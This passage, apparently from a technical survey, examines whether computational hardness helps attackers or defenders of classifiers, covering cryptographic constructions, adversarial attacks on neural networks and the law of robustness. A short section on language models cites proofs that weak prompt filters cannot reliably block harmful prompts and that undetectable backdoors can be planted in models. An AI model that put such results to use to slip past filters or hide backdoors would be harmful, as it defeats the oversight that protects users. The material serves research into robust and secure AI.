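The theorem is more flexible about accuracy. According to Degwekar and colleagues, the figures of 10% and 60% are fairly arbitrary, and the proof works whenever the square of the robust classifier's gap exceeds the largest gap an efficient learner can achieve. Suppose people classify 95% of attacked pictures correctly in each of two classes. Their gap is 0.9, which squares to 0.81. One-way functions would then exist if a universal attacker kept every efficient learner below 90.5% accuracy. A lasting shortfall of about five percentage points would be enough, so the universal attacker is the more demanding premise.

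Any polynomial running time also counts as efficient under the theorem, however long it is in practice. If learning took n^10 steps, where n is the number of input values, learning to classify CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values each, would take about 7 × 10^34 steps. Nobody could train that classifier, but the task would still belong to World 5, and the theorem would not yield a one-way function from it.

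Results on CIFAR-10 do not resemble the strict form of World 4. In the coded task, an efficient learner under attack does little better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, guessing would give 10%, while the strongest model in Bunzel's comparison reaches about 75%, after years of gains from adversarial training at larger scale. A weaker kind of hardness could still account for some of the remaining gap.

### What the constructions assume

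Even for the artificial tasks, most of the proofs depend on an unproved assumption. The table shows the status of each task as of December 2026. The last row is a variant of the parity task in which Degwekar and colleagues replaced bits with numbers modulo a large prime q. In this variant, the attacker may change every number slightly, much as someone attacking an image may change every pixel.

| Task | What its hardness rests on | Position in December 2026 |
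|---|---|---|
| Hidden directions in Gaussian data | Nothing unproved, but the result covers only SQ algorithms | A theorem, so no new algorithm can refute it |
| Blum-Blum-Shub generator | Quadratic residuosity | Would fall to a large quantum computer |
| Pseudorandom function with a code | The existence of one-way functions | Unproved; would fail if P = NP, which remains open |
| Parity checks with flipped bits | Learning parity with noise | Unproved; simple guessing already takes subexponential time |
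| Parity checks modulo a large prime | Learning with errors | Unproved; recent attacks on structured variants do not cover it |

The Blum-Blum-Shub task of Bubeck and colleagues has the clearest weakness, because Shor's algorithm on a large enough quantum computer would quickly find the two primes that serve as its key. The key is known to help against only a few flipped bits, so even a quantum learner might not withstand more.

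The coded task relies on the safest assumption of the tasks based on cryptography. It works with any one-way function, so it remains hard as long as at least one candidate function is one-way. No one-way functions exist if P = NP, meaning that a computer can solve in polynomial time every yes-or-no problem whose solutions it can check in polynomial time.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

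In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c > 0. Lance Fortnow described the new algorithm on the blog Computational Complexity, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a polynomial factor, its running time is

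2^O( n · log log n / √(log n) )

The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. With logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant set to 1, it is about 0.97n for a million variables and falls to 0.66n only when the number of variables reaches 2^100. A week later, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicted that no version of the algorithm would ever beat the standard 3-SAT method in practice, and noted that P versus NP remains open.

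The refutation therefore removes support for claims that a problem takes exponential time, but it doesn't affect the claim that 3-SAT takes more than polynomial time. One-way functions require only this weaker kind of hardness. If inverting a function takes 2^√n or even n^(log n) steps, no polynomial-time algorithm can do it.

None of the World 4 tasks needs exponential hardness. Mathematicians have long had subexponential algorithms for factoring, which are much faster than the new 3-SAT algorithm. In the parity task, a learner can guess which bits the attacker left alone. In the earlier example, the attacker flips 60 of 28,800 bits. The parity checks leave 21,600 bits free, so the learner picks 21,600 positions at random, assumes they are intact and solves for the rest. The probability that all 60 flips miss the chosen positions is about 1 in 4^60, so this takes around 10^36 attempts. With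 k flips the number of attempts is roughly 4^k, and since k grows only like √n, the total is subexponential. The new 3-SAT algorithm would be slower than this guessing method even on a formula with only n variables.

The 3-SAT algorithm does not help find a 128-bit key either. Writing the pseudorandom function as a 3-SAT problem takes thousands of variables, at least one for most steps of its computation, so trying every key is faster. Fortnow similarly points out that translating Subset Sum or the travelling salesman problem into 3-SAT creates so many variables that the algorithm gives nothing new.

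*Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, a news item by kjfriedo, reports that Akshima, Kiltz and other researchers in Bochum posted a subexponential algorithm for ordinary computers that solves the problem behind elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much internet traffic. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote at Smart's prompting, derives similar attacks on some forms of learning with errors. These attacks overtake existing methods only at extremely large problem sizes. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) notes that weakening a hardness assumption does not necessarily break a cryptographic system built on it.

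### Lattices and elliptic curves

A separate result in November 2026 came closer to the assumptions behind the robustness tasks. Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by its AI, for certain structured lattice problems, which are versions of learning with errors that repeat an algebraic pattern to keep encryption keys small. The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, roughly n^(log n), which is far faster than cryptographers had thought possible. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the algorithm does not break lattice-based cryptography. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers calculated that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to attack the smallest standard key sizes.

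The robustness task uses a version of learning with errors that has no such pattern. Anthropic reported no better attack on that version, and CIRG concluded that its other findings strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) likewise describes generic learning with errors as apparently unbroken. The same evidence supports the hardness of Bruna and colleagues' pancake-shaped data, which also follows from the hardness of unstructured lattice problems. This suggests that the obstacle in the hidden-directions task is not merely a weakness of SQ algorithms.

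*A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives a faster proven method for unstructured learning with errors, but it still takes about 2^(n / log log n) steps, which is far from polynomial. The method applies only when the errors are very small or the modulus q is larger than any polynomial in n. The robustness task meets neither condition, because its errors are of size about n and its modulus is n³.

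How much confidence an unproved assumption deserves depends partly on how hard people have tried to refute it. *How hard have we looked?* (Green, 2026) estimated this effort by having AI models screen some 16,000 candidate papers. It found that by early October, lattice problems had received about 1.7 times as many researcher-years as the elliptic-curve problem. In December, *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) reported that the US National Security Agency had announced discoveries affecting elliptic-curve cryptography, though not RSA, which relies on factoring. Past effort is thus a limited guarantee for any particular problem, which favours the coded task because it does not depend on a particular problem.

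### Hardness of learning from NP-hardness

Deriving hardness of learning from the assumption that some NP problems have no fast algorithm would be better still, since one-way functions might not exist even if that assumption is true. In 2008, Applebaum, Barak and Xiao showed that if the usual kinds of proof could establish from this assumption that learning is hard however many examples the learner has, a large hierarchy of complexity classes would collapse, which most theorists consider unlikely.

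Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, avoided the barrier by limiting the number of examples. Each rule in their construction hides the solution to a logical formula, encoded with an error-correcting code. An informative example contains the formula and a position i, and its label is the i-th bit of the encoded solution. A learner with about n examples can collect most of the encoded solution and decode it, but one with only a few has to solve the formula itself. In principle a constant number of examples is enough, but a fast learner that used so few would give a fast randomized algorithm for every problem in NP.

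This result still holds after the events of October 2026, but a sharper version does not. Blanc and colleagues used a randomized form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to show that, for some constant δ, a learner with δn examples needs exponential time. This is now false for 3-SAT formulas, because the learner can read the formula from one example and run the new algorithm. A weaker assumption could recover most of the trade-off. For example, if 3-SAT still takes at least 2^(n^0.9) steps, the same proof shows that learning from about n^0.9 examples is slow.

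Blanc and colleagues' construction does not involve an attacker. Gourdeau and colleagues' argument should add one, since it turns any hard learning problem into a hard robust learning problem without using more examples. The resulting task would be easy to learn on unaltered inputs but NP-hard to learn robustly from few examples. A defender could avoid this difficulty by collecting about n examples, so it is a milder obstacle than the coded task, where more data of the same kind never helps.

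## Does computational hardness hinder the attacker or only the defender?

In every task described so far, the defender faces the hard computation. Hardness could also work against the attacker, if adversarial examples existed but took too long to find. The answer depends on which of three problems is hard:

- learning a robust classifier from examples
- finding an adversarial example for a given classifier and input
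- proving that no adversarial example exists for that classifier and input

The attacker has to find a harmful change to an input, while the defender has to learn a model that resists such changes. A failed attack may have missed a harmful change, so anyone who wants a guarantee needs a proof that none exists.

These problems can differ enormously in difficulty within a single task. In Degwekar and colleagues' coded task, a robust learner would have to break a pseudorandom function, while the attacker only has to overwrite the label bit. Anyone who holds the key can also easily prove that their classifier is robust, because the decoder corrects every pattern of flips within the budget.

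Attacks in the related tasks require just as little computation, so limiting attackers' computing power would not protect anyone. Stronger cryptography would even hurt the defender, because it makes the key harder to learn without slowing the attacker.

### A classifier that only a very long computation can fool

*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) gave the first proof that hardness can help the defender. It constructs a task with computational robustness, meaning that adversarial examples exist but no efficient attacker can find them.

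They define success through a game, as cryptographers do. The defender trains a classifier, draws a fresh input and gives the attacker both the input and its label. The attacker may run the classifier on any other inputs before returning an altered version of the one it was given. The attacker wins if the alteration stays within the perturbation budget and the classifier gives a wrong label. The classifier may also answer "tampered", in which case the attacker loses. Giving that answer to an unaltered input counts as an error, so a classifier cannot succeed by rejecting everything.

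The construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a private key computes a short string, the signature, from a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An efficient attacker without the private key cannot produce a valid signature for a new message, although an exhaustive search would eventually find one.

Garg and colleagues start with any task that has an accurate but fragile classifier h. They produce each input of the new task as follows:

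1. Draw an input x and its label from the original task.
2. Generate a new pair of keys and sign x with the private key.
3. Encode the public key with an error-correcting code.
4. Join x, the signature and the encoded public key into one input, and keep the original label.

The new classifier decodes the public key and checks the signature. If the check fails it answers "tampered", and otherwise it answers h(x).

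An attacker who changes x needs a new signature but lacks the private key to make one. The attacker could generate a new key pair and sign anything, but would then have to replace the public key inside the input, and the code ensures that this takes more changes than the budget allows. Changing only the signature achieves nothing, because h still receives the original x.

One pair of keys for the whole task would be simpler, but the learner would then need to get the public key from somewhere other than the examples, and nobody without the private key could generate new examples.

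Suppose that flipping 200 bits of x is enough to fool h and that a signature has 512 bits. The attacker may flip up to 1,000 bits, and the code protects the public key against that many flips. An attacker with unlimited time flips the 200 bits, tries signatures until one passes and writes it into the input, using at most 712 flips in total. An efficient attacker may well find the same 200 bits but cannot find a signature that passes.

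Garg and colleagues proved that an efficient attacker can raise the new classifier's error rate only negligibly above the error rate of the original classifier h on unaltered inputs. An attacker with unlimited computation can fool the new classifier at least as often as it can fool h, if its perturbation budget is larger by the length of a signature.

Some classifiers, such as one that reads traffic signs for a moving car, cannot answer "tampered". For such cases, Garg and colleagues built a different task with two classes. Each input contains an encoded message, an encoded public key and many copies of one string. In class 1 the string is a valid signature of the message, and in class 0 it is not. The classifier answers 1 if at least one copy is valid. To turn a 1 into a 0, an attacker would have to damage every copy, which exceeds the perturbation budget. To turn a 0 into a 1, the attacker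 needs only one valid signature, but computing it takes too long. An attacker with unlimited computing power can compute it and so fool the classifier on every input from class 0, half of all inputs.

Both constructions need signatures far shorter than the input. Garg and colleagues obtain them from one-way functions that take exponential time to invert, but it is enough to assume that inverting the function on m bits takes at least 2^(m^c) steps for some constant c > 0. The 3-SAT algorithm of October 2026 does not undermine this weaker assumption.

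The first construction also works when the original task is hard to learn robustly. Every classifier an efficient learner can produce for the new task then has adversarial examples near almost all inputs, but the task has a classifier whose adversarial examples no efficient attacker can find. A learner might therefore be able to keep efficient attackers from finding adversarial examples even when it cannot eliminate them.

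The classifier h itself remains as fragile as before, and the signature only shows that nobody has altered x since the holder of the private key signed it. The proof also assumes that the attacker's budget limits changes to the public key as well as to x. An attacker who could submit a new file could generate a key pair and sign any picture. Garg and colleagues left open whether natural tasks such as image classification can have computational robustness.

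### Computational robustness requires hard problems in NP

Garg and colleagues also proved a converse. Suppose that efficient attackers fool a classifier on at most 10% of inputs, while unlimited attackers fool it on 60%. If some efficient procedure can generate the data and train the classifier, then NP contains problems that are hard on average, and not merely in rare cases. The proof turns the attack into a logical formula:

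1. Train the classifier and draw a fresh input x with its label.
2. Write down the condition that some x′ lies within the budget of x and receives a wrong label. Checking a proposed x′ is fast, so a standard method converts the condition into a formula whose unknowns describe x′.
3. Repeat this many times and ask for solutions to at least 35% of the formulas, halfway between the two success rates.

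About 60% of the formulas have a solution, so a large batch almost always meets the target. An efficient algorithm that met the target too reliably would amount to an attacker with a success rate above 10%, which contradicts the premise. Combining many batches makes the algorithm's chance of success negligible.

So if P = NP, no classifier of this kind can be computationally robust, because an efficient attacker could solve the formulas. Garg and colleagues could not show that computational robustness also implies that one-way functions exist. Constructing one would require generating formulas together with their solutions, and this procedure produces a formula without finding an x′ that satisfies it.

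### Independent coordinates make attacks easy

For some data, hardness cannot protect the defender. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) proves this for inputs with n independent coordinates, such as strings of coin flips. If a classifier has a constant error rate, however small, a polynomial-time attacker can turn nearly every input into a misclassified one by changing on the order of √n coordinates. An altered input counts as misclassified when the classifier's label differs from that input's true label.

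Such errors always exist nearby because of the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Suppose a classifier labels strings of 10,000 coin flips and is wrong on 1% of them. A standard inequality then guarantees that at least 99% of all strings lie within about 300 flips of an error. The attacker still does not know which bits to flip, and there are far too many combinations to try. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's attack instead works through the coordinates in order. At each one, it uses random sampling to estimate how a change would affect the chance of ending at an error, and makes the change if it raises that chance noticeably. The attacker must be able to run the classifier, look up true labels and draw fresh inputs, but does not need to see inside the classifier.

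This theorem doesn't contradict the signature construction, because a signature's coordinates depend on the rest of the input. The pixels of a photograph aren't independent either, since neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. The theorem also lets the attacker change a few coordinates by any amount, whereas the usual budget for images allows a slight change to every pixel. Neither result is therefore enough to determine whether an image classifier could be computationally robust.

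### Why NP-hardness has not protected real networks

Finding adversarial examples for neural networks is NP-hard, which might seem to protect the defender. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves this for ReLU networks, which combine sums, multiplication by constants and the function max(t, 0). Deciding whether any change within the budget alters such a network's label is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in NP. Finding the smallest harmful change is at least as hard. The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network can compute any logical formula, so changing the network's label can require finding values that satisfy the formula.

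However, NP-hardness concerns the worst case. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm handles every neural network and input, but one may still handle nearly all those that occur in practice. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) gives the example of cliques, groups of points in a graph that are all linked to one another. Finding the largest clique is NP-hard in general, but an efficient algorithm can find a clique hidden in a random graph if the clique is large enough.

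Random neural networks turn out to be easy to attack. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied networks of the form

f(x) = (1/√k) × Σ aᵢ ψ(wᵢ · x)

Here k is the number of neurons, ψ is a simple function such as ReLU, and the weights wᵢ and signs aᵢ are random. The label is the sign of f(x). They proved that one step along the gradient, the direction in which f changes fastest, flips the label with high probability. The step is tiny compared with the input when the input has many dimensions.

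In a wide ReLU network with random weights, the score f(x) and its gradient both typically have a magnitude of about 0.7 for an input with d values and length √d. If f were exactly linear, a step of length 2 along the gradient could change the score by 1.4, which is enough to flip the label for about 95% of such networks. This step is less than 4% of the input's length when d is 3,072, and 0.2% when d is one million.

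Bubeck and colleagues showed that f is almost linear over such distances, because its gradient barely changes until the input moves a distance comparable to √d. This confirms for random networks the explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues gave earlier for why one step fooled their image classifier.

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the theorem to any fixed number of layers, provided that the widest layer is not exponentially wider than the narrowest. The size of the guaranteed step relative to the input still shrinks like 1/√d, but the constant grows exponentially with the number of layers. Very deep random networks have no adversarial examples because they compute a nearly constant function, but a constant function is useless as a classifier. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*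 (2022) covers activation functions other than ReLU.

None of these theorems applies to trained networks. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether training preserves the near-linear behaviour. Adversarial training at least weakens it, since Mądry and colleagues found that models trained against one-step attacks resist those attacks but not multi-step ones. As Bubeck and colleagues acknowledge, theory does not yet explain this well.

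Marro and Lombardi measured how close ordinary attacks come to the smallest harmful change on small trained networks. The networks had about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, and two thirds of the networks were adversarially trained. For each of about 2,250 images from MNIST and as many from CIFAR-10, they ran six standard attacks and random noise, then computed the true minimum with an exact solver. On average, the smallest change the attacks found was 4.1% larger than the minimum on MNIST and 2.2% larger on CIFAR-10.

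A faster version of the attacks did about as well and took around eight hours on a single desktop computer. The full experiment, including the exact solver, took about 45,000 processor-core hours. Finding a near-minimal change took little computation, and most of the total went into proving that no smaller change existed. The averages leave out 12% of the MNIST examples and 16% of the CIFAR-10 examples, for which the solver could not establish the minimum, so they may understate the difficulty of the hardest cases.

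### Is robust training harder than attack?

Marro and Lombardi also proved that robust training is in a higher complexity class than attack. An attacker looks for a change that alters the label, while a defender looks for parameters such that no change alters the label, which nests one search inside another. Problems with this nested form make up the class Σ₂ᴾ. Most theorists believe that some of them would remain hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem in a single step.

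| Problem for a ReLU network | Form of the question | Worst-case complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Find an adversarial example | Is there a change that alters the label? | NP-complete |
| Prove that none exists | Does every change leave the label alone? | coNP-complete |
| Make the network robust on one input | Are there parameters for which every change leaves the label alone? | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |

Marro and Lombardi suggest that this asymmetry is one reason attackers have broken so many published defences. They note that nested logical problems of this kind are much harder in practice than ordinary ones, and they expect the same of robust training.

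However, their theorem is weaker evidence than it looks. It does not require the network to be accurate, so an ordinary network with unrestricted weights can be made robust by setting every weight to zero, which makes it give the same answer to every input. The hard cases are therefore networks whose parameters may take only certain values. Requiring accuracy on many images would rule out the trivial solution, but the theorem does not show how hard training would then be. Like the NP-hardness of attack, the result concerns the worst case, and a defender can choose which network to train.

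The defender can also reverse the asymmetry by doing some of the work after receiving an input. Marro and Lombardi propose a check, Counter-Attack, that attacks each incoming input and flags it if a change within the budget alters the label. Suppose an attacker has changed a picture of a cat, within the budget, so that the model labels it "dog". The original picture is then within the budget of the altered one and has a different label, so an exact check must flag the altered picture.

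To get past the defender's check, an attacker needs a larger budget than the check uses. The attacker must also find a change that alters the label while leaving the new input robust. This nested search is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, whereas the defender's check is only NP-hard.

The drawback is that the check also flags unaltered inputs on which the model is fragile. With the strongest CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison, Counter-Attack would flag at least 18% of unaltered images, the share that the model classifies correctly as they are but misclassifies under attack. An exact check would also be far too slow for a model of that size. Marro and Lombardi present the method as a proof of concept, to be used alongside robust training.

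### Choosing a classifier that is easy to check

Since defenders choose their own classifier, they can look for one whose robustness is easy to prove. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* does this for Gaussian data. Its algorithm learns a polynomial P and uses the value of P to label each input. Checking whether an attacker could change the label would require the largest and smallest values of P within distance r of the input, which are NP-hard to compute in general.

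Instead, the algorithm learns a function Q(x, a) with one extra coordinate, a, and aims for Q to satisfy

‖∇ₓQ‖ ≤ ∂Q/∂a

Under this condition, Q rises at least as fast along the extra coordinate a as it can fall along any direction in the input space. If an attacker moves x by at most r, moving back to x while raising a from 0 to r cannot lower Q, so Q(x, r) is at least as large as any value the attacker can reach. By the same reasoning, Q(x, −r) is no larger than any of those values. Two evaluations of Q therefore replace the NP-hard search. The algorithm enforces the condition only on average, then smooths Q to make the bounds reliable.

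The resulting classifier is robust, and for small r learning it takes almost the same time as the best known methods for learning without robustness. But both are slow. If the probability that an input lies within r of the boundary is at most r, and the learner accepts an excess error of 10%, learning the robust classifier takes time roughly d^100, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. The paper describes provable robustness for modern large systems as still far out of reach.

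### Unequal computing power

In practice, one side may have more computing power than the other. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) studies how large this difference must be to matter. In their model, the attacker may submit any input, not only a slightly altered natural one, and the defender may flag suspicious inputs.

It has been proved that every classification task learnable with modest resources has a single attack that works against every weaker defender, a single defence that withstands every weaker attacker, or both. "Weaker" here means having roughly the square root of the other side's computing power, so if the stronger side can perform 10^12 operations, the weaker side can perform about 10^6. The proof treats attack and defence as a zero-sum game and shows that the side with the advantage needs to mix only a few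 strategies.

The guarantees are modest. With one choice of constants, either the attack makes weaker defenders err on about 10% of its inputs, or the defence keeps errors under attack to 25% unless the rates at which it flags the attacker's inputs and natural inputs differ by at least 1 in 20,000. The result is still relevant to the theorem of Degwekar and colleagues, which requires one attacker that works against every learner. In this model, an attacker with enough extra computing power can meet such a requirement whenever no comparable defence exists.

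For generative tasks, where a question can have many valid answers, Gluch and colleagues found a case in which hardness helps a defender who computes after seeing the question. In their artificial task, each question gives a point in a long step-by-step computation, and a valid answer must carry the computation further. A fixed model can go only as far as its training had time to reach, so an attacker can feed the model's answers back as new questions until the model fails. Encryption hides how far along each question is, so the model cannot reject the late ones. A defender who can do fresh work on each question continues the computation from the point given. The proof relies on several strong cryptographic assumptions.

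### Language models and defences in use

Known results on language models mostly favour the attacker. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under a cryptographic assumption that, for some contrived models, no prompt filter much weaker than the model it guards can reliably block harmful prompts. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that outside tests cannot always establish whether a model is robust.

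No defence deployed in 2025 or 2026 appears to depend on a hardness assumption for its security. Adversarial training offers no guarantee. Guarantees based on the Lipschitz constant hold even against attackers with unlimited computing power, so they do not need a hardness assumption.

Defences that compute after receiving an input come closest to the theory, but the evidence for them is experimental. Gluch and colleagues cite 2022 tests by Croce and co-authors, in which no such defence for image classifiers improved on a fixed model once the attacks took the defence into account. They also cite 2025 experiments by Zaremba and co-authors, in which longer reasoning made language models more robust against many, but not all, kinds of attack. Nobody has shown that defeating these models would require solving a problem cryptographers believe is hard.

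A service could get such a guarantee today by accepting only inputs signed by trusted devices. But this would exclude most of the pictures and text that people want to submit, and the classifier itself would be as easy to fool as before.

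## Why does a smooth fit to noisy data need so many parameters?

The law of robustness concerns a model's size, not the computation needed to train it, and its proof is a counting argument. A smooth function of many variables is almost constant on typical inputs, so any one such function has almost no chance of fitting random errors in the labels. A model can fit these errors smoothly only if it has an astronomical number of functions to choose from, which requires many parameters. Amin Karbasi of Yale described the proof as "very elementary" in Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Prove Why Bigger Neural Networks Do Better*.

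According to the law of robustness, a smooth fit to n data points needs about n × d parameters, where d is the number of values in each input. Researchers used to expect that fitting n points would take about n parameters, just as a straight line has two parameters and can pass through any two points.

### The theorem

The theorem concerns n independent training examples. Each pairs an input x, scaled so that its typical length is about 1, with a label y between −1 and 1. There are three assumptions:

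- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that every smooth function is nearly constant on most of them.
- The labels contain noise. The noise level, written σ², is the part of their variation that the input cannot predict. It is the variance that remains in y once x is known, averaged over the inputs.
- The model has p parameters of bounded size, and a small change in the parameters changes the output only slightly.

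Now suppose that the model's average squared error on the training examples is at most σ² − ε. Here ε is the amount by which the training error falls below the noise level, not the perturbation budget. Then, with high probability over the choice of examples, the model's Lipschitz constant L satisfies

L ≥ (ε/σ) × √(nd/p)

up to a constant factor and a logarithm. The inequality holds for every setting of the p parameters at once, so it makes no difference how training arrived at them.

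If each label is a coin flip between −1 and 1, the input doesn't help predict it, and σ² = 1. If the labels are mostly right but a random 10% have the wrong sign, the average label for a given input is 0.8 or −0.8, so σ² = 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. A model that fits every label exactly has zero training error, so ε equals σ² and the factor ε/σ equals σ.

### Why smooth functions hardly vary

Isoperimetry is named after an old geometry problem, which asks what shape encloses a given volume with the smallest surface. Among regions that cover half of a sphere's surface, a hemisphere has the shortest boundary. In 784 dimensions, a hemisphere of a sphere of radius 1 covers about 99.7% of the surface when widened by a distance of 0.1. Any other region that covers half the surface will cover at least as much when widened by the same distance.

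Any function on this sphere with a Lipschitz constant of 1 is at or below its median on at least half of the sphere. Nearly every other point lies within 0.1 of that half, and the function can rise by at most 0.1 over that distance. It therefore exceeds its median by more than 0.1 on at most about 0.3% of the sphere. By the same argument, it falls more than 0.1 below its median on an equally small share.

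The formal definition extends this property to other distributions. Inputs satisfy isoperimetry if every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L obeys

P( |f(x) − average of f| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 × exp( −d t² / (2cL²) )

for every t ≥ 0, where c is a fixed number that equals 1 for suitably scaled Gaussian inputs. With d = 784, L = 1 and c = 1, the function differs from its average by 0.2 or more on at most 3 inputs in 10 million.

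A function's value typically deviates from its average by at most about L/√d, which is L/28 in this example. The labels differ from their average by 1, so a function with L = 1 is far too flat to follow them on typical inputs. A function would need an L of about 28 to typically vary as much as the labels do.

Real data often form clusters, and a smooth function can take a different value on each one. Bubeck and Sellke allow for this by requiring isoperimetry only within each cluster, as long as there are far fewer clusters than training examples.

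### What a model must do to get below the noise level

Write each label as y = g(x) + z. Here g(x) is the average label for input x, and z is the noise. No function of x has a lower expected squared error than g, whose error on new data is σ². Das, Batra and Srivastava (2024), in *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence*, therefore describe fitting below the noise level as achieving a lower training error than the best possible predictor could expect. A model can do this only by memorising some of the noise, as the following expansion shows:

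average of (f − y)² = average of (f − g)² − 2 × average of z(f − g) + average of z²

All the averages are over the training examples. The last term is close to σ² when n is large, and the first cannot be negative. If the total is at most σ² − ε, the average of z(f − g) must be at least about ε/2. The function g does not depend on the noise, so the average of z × g is close to zero. That leaves

average of z × f ≥ about ε/2

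In other words, f must tend to be high where the noise happened to be positive and low where it happened to be negative.

This is easy to check with coin-flip labels. A model that always outputs 0 has an average squared error of 1, which is the noise level, and its average product with the noise is 0. A model that outputs half of each label, 0.5 or −0.5, has an average squared error of 0.25. This is 0.75 below the noise level, so its average product with the noise should be at least 0.375, and it is 0.5.

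### The odds for a single function

Fix one function with Lipschitz constant L before drawing the training examples. How likely is it to follow their noise?

A function is the sum of its average value and its deviations from that average. The average value is a constant, and multiplying the noise by a constant gives positive and negative terms that largely cancel. It therefore contributes almost nothing to matching the noise, so the deviations have to produce the match. At each training example, the product of the noise and the deviation is zero on average and has a typical size of at most σL/√d. Over n independent examples, the average product has a typical size of at most σL/√(nd).

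To reach ε/2, this average must exceed its typical size by a factor of about ε√(nd)/(σL). The probability that a sum of independent terms lands k standard deviations from its mean falls roughly like exp(−k²/2). Ignoring constants, the probability that the function follows the noise is therefore

exp( −(ε/σ)² × nd/L² )

The probability that a given smooth function exactly fits coin-flip labels is exp(−nd/L²). With n = 60,000 examples, d = 784 dimensions and L = 1, the exponent is about −47 million. The probability of guessing 60,000 coin flips correctly is much higher, at 2^(−60,000), or about exp(−42,000). The smooth function is less likely to match the labels because it would have to take values near 1 and −1 on inputs where it hardly varies.

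### From one function to every function in the model

A model with p parameters can represent many functions, and training can pick whichever fits best. The proof counts these functions by rounding each parameter to a fine grid, which works because the parameters are bounded and small changes in them barely affect the output. With 1,000 grid values for each parameter, there are 1,000^p functions, or about exp(6.9p). The 6.9 is the logarithm of 1,000, so a finer grid increases it only slightly, and this is the source of the logarithm in the theorem. Apart from that factor, the model can be treated as a list of about exp(p) functions.

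Rounding could make a smooth function steeper. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) gives a short, self-contained version of the argument that avoids this problem by listing only functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most L.

The last step is a union bound: the probability that at least one function on a list succeeds is at most the sum of their individual probabilities. For coin-flip labels this gives

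exp(p) × exp(−nd/L²) = exp(p − nd/L²)

If p is well below nd/L², this probability is practically zero, so almost certainly no parameter setting fits the labels with a Lipschitz constant of L or less. A smooth fit therefore requires p to be at least about nd/L². Rearranging gives L ≥ √(nd/p), and keeping track of ε and σ gives the full theorem.

Isoperimetry brings the dimension d into the result. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of inputs. For a function with values between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of following the noise to about exp(−n), however steep the function is. The same counting argument then shows only that p must be at least about n, which is the old expectation. Isoperimetry gives a stronger limit when L is below about √d. For arbitrary bounded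 data, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves a bound of order √(n/p), which is weaker by a factor of √d.

### The numbers for 60,000 examples

MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. The table is for an artificial data set of the same size whose inputs satisfy isoperimetry in all 784 dimensions, which real digits do not. The product nd is about 47 million. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the table gives the smallest L that the law allows for a model that fits every label exactly.

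| Parameters | Parameters per example | Coin-flip labels | 10% of labels wrong | 1% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 1 | 28 | 17 | 5.6 |
| 600,000 | 10 | 9 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 47 million | 784 | 1 | below 1 | below 1 |

A lower bound below 1 on the Lipschitz constant imposes no real restriction. Random inputs of length 1 lie about 1.4 apart, so any function that goes from −1 at one input to 1 at another must already have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 1.4.

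Because of the square root, ten times as many parameters reduce the bound on L only by a factor of about 3, and halving it takes four times as many. The number needed also depends on how noisy the labels are. For L to be about 1, the law requires 47 million parameters with coin-flip labels, 17 million when 10% of the labels are wrong, and 1.9 million when 1% are.

For an input that scores 1, an L of 28 guarantees that the label stays the same only for changes smaller than 3.6% of the input's length. An L of 9 raises this limit to 11%.

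The omitted factors lower the bound substantially. In Shmalo's version for two-layer networks, the number inside the logarithm is larger than nd, so the logarithmic factor alone divides the bound by more than 4. This would reduce 28 to less than 7, and the proof's constants reduce it further. The table therefore shows how the requirement grows with the data and the model, but its entries are not guaranteed minimums for a data set of this size.

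### A model that nearly reaches the bound

Could a cleverer proof show that a smooth fit needs even more parameters? For data like these it could not, apart from constants and logarithms, because a simple model nearly reaches the bound. It places one bump on each training input:

f(x) = Σ yᵢ × max(0, 1 − 2‖x − xᵢ‖)

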